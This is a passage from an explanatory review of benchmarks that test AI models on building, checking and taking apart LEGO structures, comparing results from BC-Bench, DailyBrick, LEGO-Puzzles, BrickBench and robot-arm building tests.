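The difference in prompts probably does not explain the whole gap. Zhang and colleagues combined published baseline scores with their own measurements, under different rules for what counts as valid. The paper also gives DailyBrick's pass rate with Qwen3.6-27B as 96 percent in two tables and 100 percent in another. The paper is reasonable evidence that the harness helps, but does not show that GPT-6 Astra can reliably build valid objects by itself.

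BrickGPT's builds, like GPT-6 Luna's simple stacks, were valid but matched the requests poorly. Kulits and colleagues checked the builds against the prompts with yes/no questions, such as whether a requested object was present, and BrickGPT's builds passed only 2 percent of these checks.

### What the two designs ask of a model

BC-Bench fixes the target and requires exact numbers from the model, while DailyBrick leaves the target open and uses software to calculate many of the numbers. A model could therefore do well in DailyBrick despite poor spatial perception, or in BC-Bench without being able to plan, since the BC-Bench manual already divides the object into steps.

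DailyBrick also lets a model avoid difficulties. If a curved hull is hard to build, a boxy ship still satisfies the request. BC-Bench has only one correct answer per step, apart from symmetries and identical bricks. The difference between 14 and 97 percent therefore does not show that models build seven times better when they write programs. A fairer comparison would have DailyBrick reproduce the BC-Bench objects from their pictures.

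DailyBrick is the more relevant test of composability, in the sense of assembling parts into a new whole, because the model has to decide what the parts of a ship or a house should be. It is also a better test of steerability because the request can vary. But its automatic checks do not cover design quality. Zhang and colleagues show valid builds with inconsistent colours, excessive repetition and accidental asymmetry.

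### Questions about pictures of bricks

*LEGO-Puzzles* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests perception and planning without asking for coordinates. It asked 29 models 1,100 questions about pictures of LEGO builds, such as which of two bricks is higher or what the object will look like after the next step. The best model, GPT-5, scored 72.0 percent, compared with 27.5 percent for guessing. On a smaller set of 220 questions, people scored 93.6 percent and GPT-5 71.8 percent. Models did especially badly on questions about height, tending to choose the brick that was higher in the picture even when it was lower in the build.

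In a separate planning test, the model sees the start and end of a build that takes k steps, along with 2k pictures, half of them wrong. It has to choose the k correct pictures and put them in order. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 90 percent with one step to zero with eight, while five people made no mistakes at any length. Each length had only 20 problems, and the test gets harder quickly as k grows. A random guess has a one in two chance of being right with one step, and about a one in 519 million chance with eight.

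GPT-5 usually failed by choosing the wrong pictures. When it chose the right set, it almost always put them in the right order. Tang and colleagues made some of the wrong pictures by changing a part's type, colour or position, so GPT-5 may have failed partly because it overlooked small visual differences. Even with eight steps, about 65 percent of the pictures it chose were correct, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

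In *LEGO Co-builder*, Huang, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could recognize when someone had completed an assembly step correctly. They took pictures from 65 official LEGO manuals and made three incorrect versions of each by moving the part added in that step. GPT-4o scored best, with an F1 of 40.5 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted pictures that were correct) and recall (the share of correct pictures that the model accepted).

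That score is worse than it looks, because a model that accepted every picture would get an F1 of 40 percent, from 25 percent precision and 100 percent recall. Qwen-VL nearly did this, accepting 98 percent of the incorrect pictures and scoring 39.8 percent. GPT-4o accepted 43 percent of the incorrect pictures and, judging from its F1, about 58 percent of the correct ones. It could tell them apart slightly, but not well enough to check them reliably.

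### Taking an object apart

Composability includes breaking things down, which most brick tests leave out. One LEGO-Puzzles task comes close to testing this. It shows a finished stage and asks which of several pictures shows a correct earlier one, but the model does not have to remove any bricks. GPT-5 answered 73 percent of these questions correctly, while guessing would score 25 percent.

*Break and Make* (Walsman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tests disassembly directly. In its simulator, a program can turn an unfamiliar LEGO object around and remove bricks one at a time, which may reveal others hidden inside. The program then has to rebuild the object from memory in an empty workspace. The task tests both halves of composability, because a program that takes the object apart without learning how the bricks connect will fail to rebuild it.

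The researchers trained small networks for the task and scored the rebuilt objects from 0 to 1, deducting for missing and extra bricks. On random objects made from six types of brick, the network that did best on larger objects scored 0.87 for using the right bricks when the object had two bricks, 0.64 when it had four and 0.38 when it had eight. When the bricks also had to be in the right places, the scores were 0.57, 0.25 and 0.12. On eight-brick pieces of real LEGO sets, the score for having the right bricks in the right places was 0.04. These networks were not language models, so the scores do not show what a current chatbot could do.

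*WorkBenchMark* (2026) describes a search program that finds a building order by removing bricks from the finished object and then reversing the sequence. Only a few bricks can come off at each step, so the program has fewer options to consider than when building from a loose pile.

Carrying out a disassembly is harder than planning one. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Selective Robotic Disassembly* (2025) tested two models trained to control a robot that removes components from desktop computers. Both completed several early steps, but neither finished the task alone. They failed mainly where the robot had to position itself precisely or touch a part. Adding a simple rule-based controller allowed the system to complete the disassembly.

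### Where late-2026 models stand

The newest model in the published BC-Bench results is GPT-5.4, so they do not cover the leading models of late 2026. BrickBench, from October 2026, tests 11 newer models. In one setting, a model may use only the 783 pieces of a particular LEGO set. It has tools for joining bricks and finding collisions and unstable parts.

With these tools, GPT-6 Astra produced a valid build for all 100 prompts in this setting, and its builds satisfied 96 percent of the yes/no questions about what the prompts requested. Ten of the 11 models produced valid builds at least 97 percent of the time. The main constraint was probably the choice of parts, because the set has 104 types and the full library has more than 14,000. The number of pieces in stock probably mattered less, since GPT-6 Astra used an average of only 110.

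Across all three settings, removing the tools lowered GPT-6 Astra's valid builds from 100 to 40 percent, and GPT-5.6 Luna produced only one valid build in 300. But the builds still looked right, judging by the yes/no questions. GPT-6 Astra's score fell by about one point, and Luna's rose by two, perhaps because it no longer had to make its designs buildable. These models can plan a recognizable object from parts, but they need software to make the parts fit together reliably. The validity check treats connected bricks as if they were glued, so a build that passes might still sag or come apart.

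People familiar with LEGO were shown pairs of builds of similar size, one designed by a human and the other by one of nine of the models or, in a few cases, a specialized system. They correctly identified the human design in 323 of 360 pairs. The two designs in a pair had different subjects, which may have provided clues, but Kulits and colleagues also observed that the models used parts, proportion and surface detail less skilfully.

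In *Words to World*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the task more physical by having models build with two simulated robot arms, using cameras to see. In one test, the model has to reproduce a specified structure, and in another it receives only a purpose and designs a structure to serve it. The table gives success rates for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, each with two harnesses.

| Model and harness | Specified structure | Own design for a purpose |
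|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 50% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Pi | 10% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 25% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5, Pi | 0% | 70% |

All four combinations did better when the model could choose the design. BC-Bench and DailyBrick show a similar contrast, but here the same models used the same arms in both tests. The two tests were scored differently, and each system faced only 10 to 30 cases per task, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The harness also affected results on the specified structures, where GPT-6 Astra's score dropped from 50 to 10 percent when it used Pi.

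Many failures came from errors in perception. Dai and colleagues found that models often left bricks overlapping instead of properly joined, and missed misalignments of a few millimetres even with several camera views. Larger errors could also remain after a correction. In one case, Claude Opus 5 retrieved a base brick that had moved and turned upside down, put it back in place without turning it over, and continued building on top of it.
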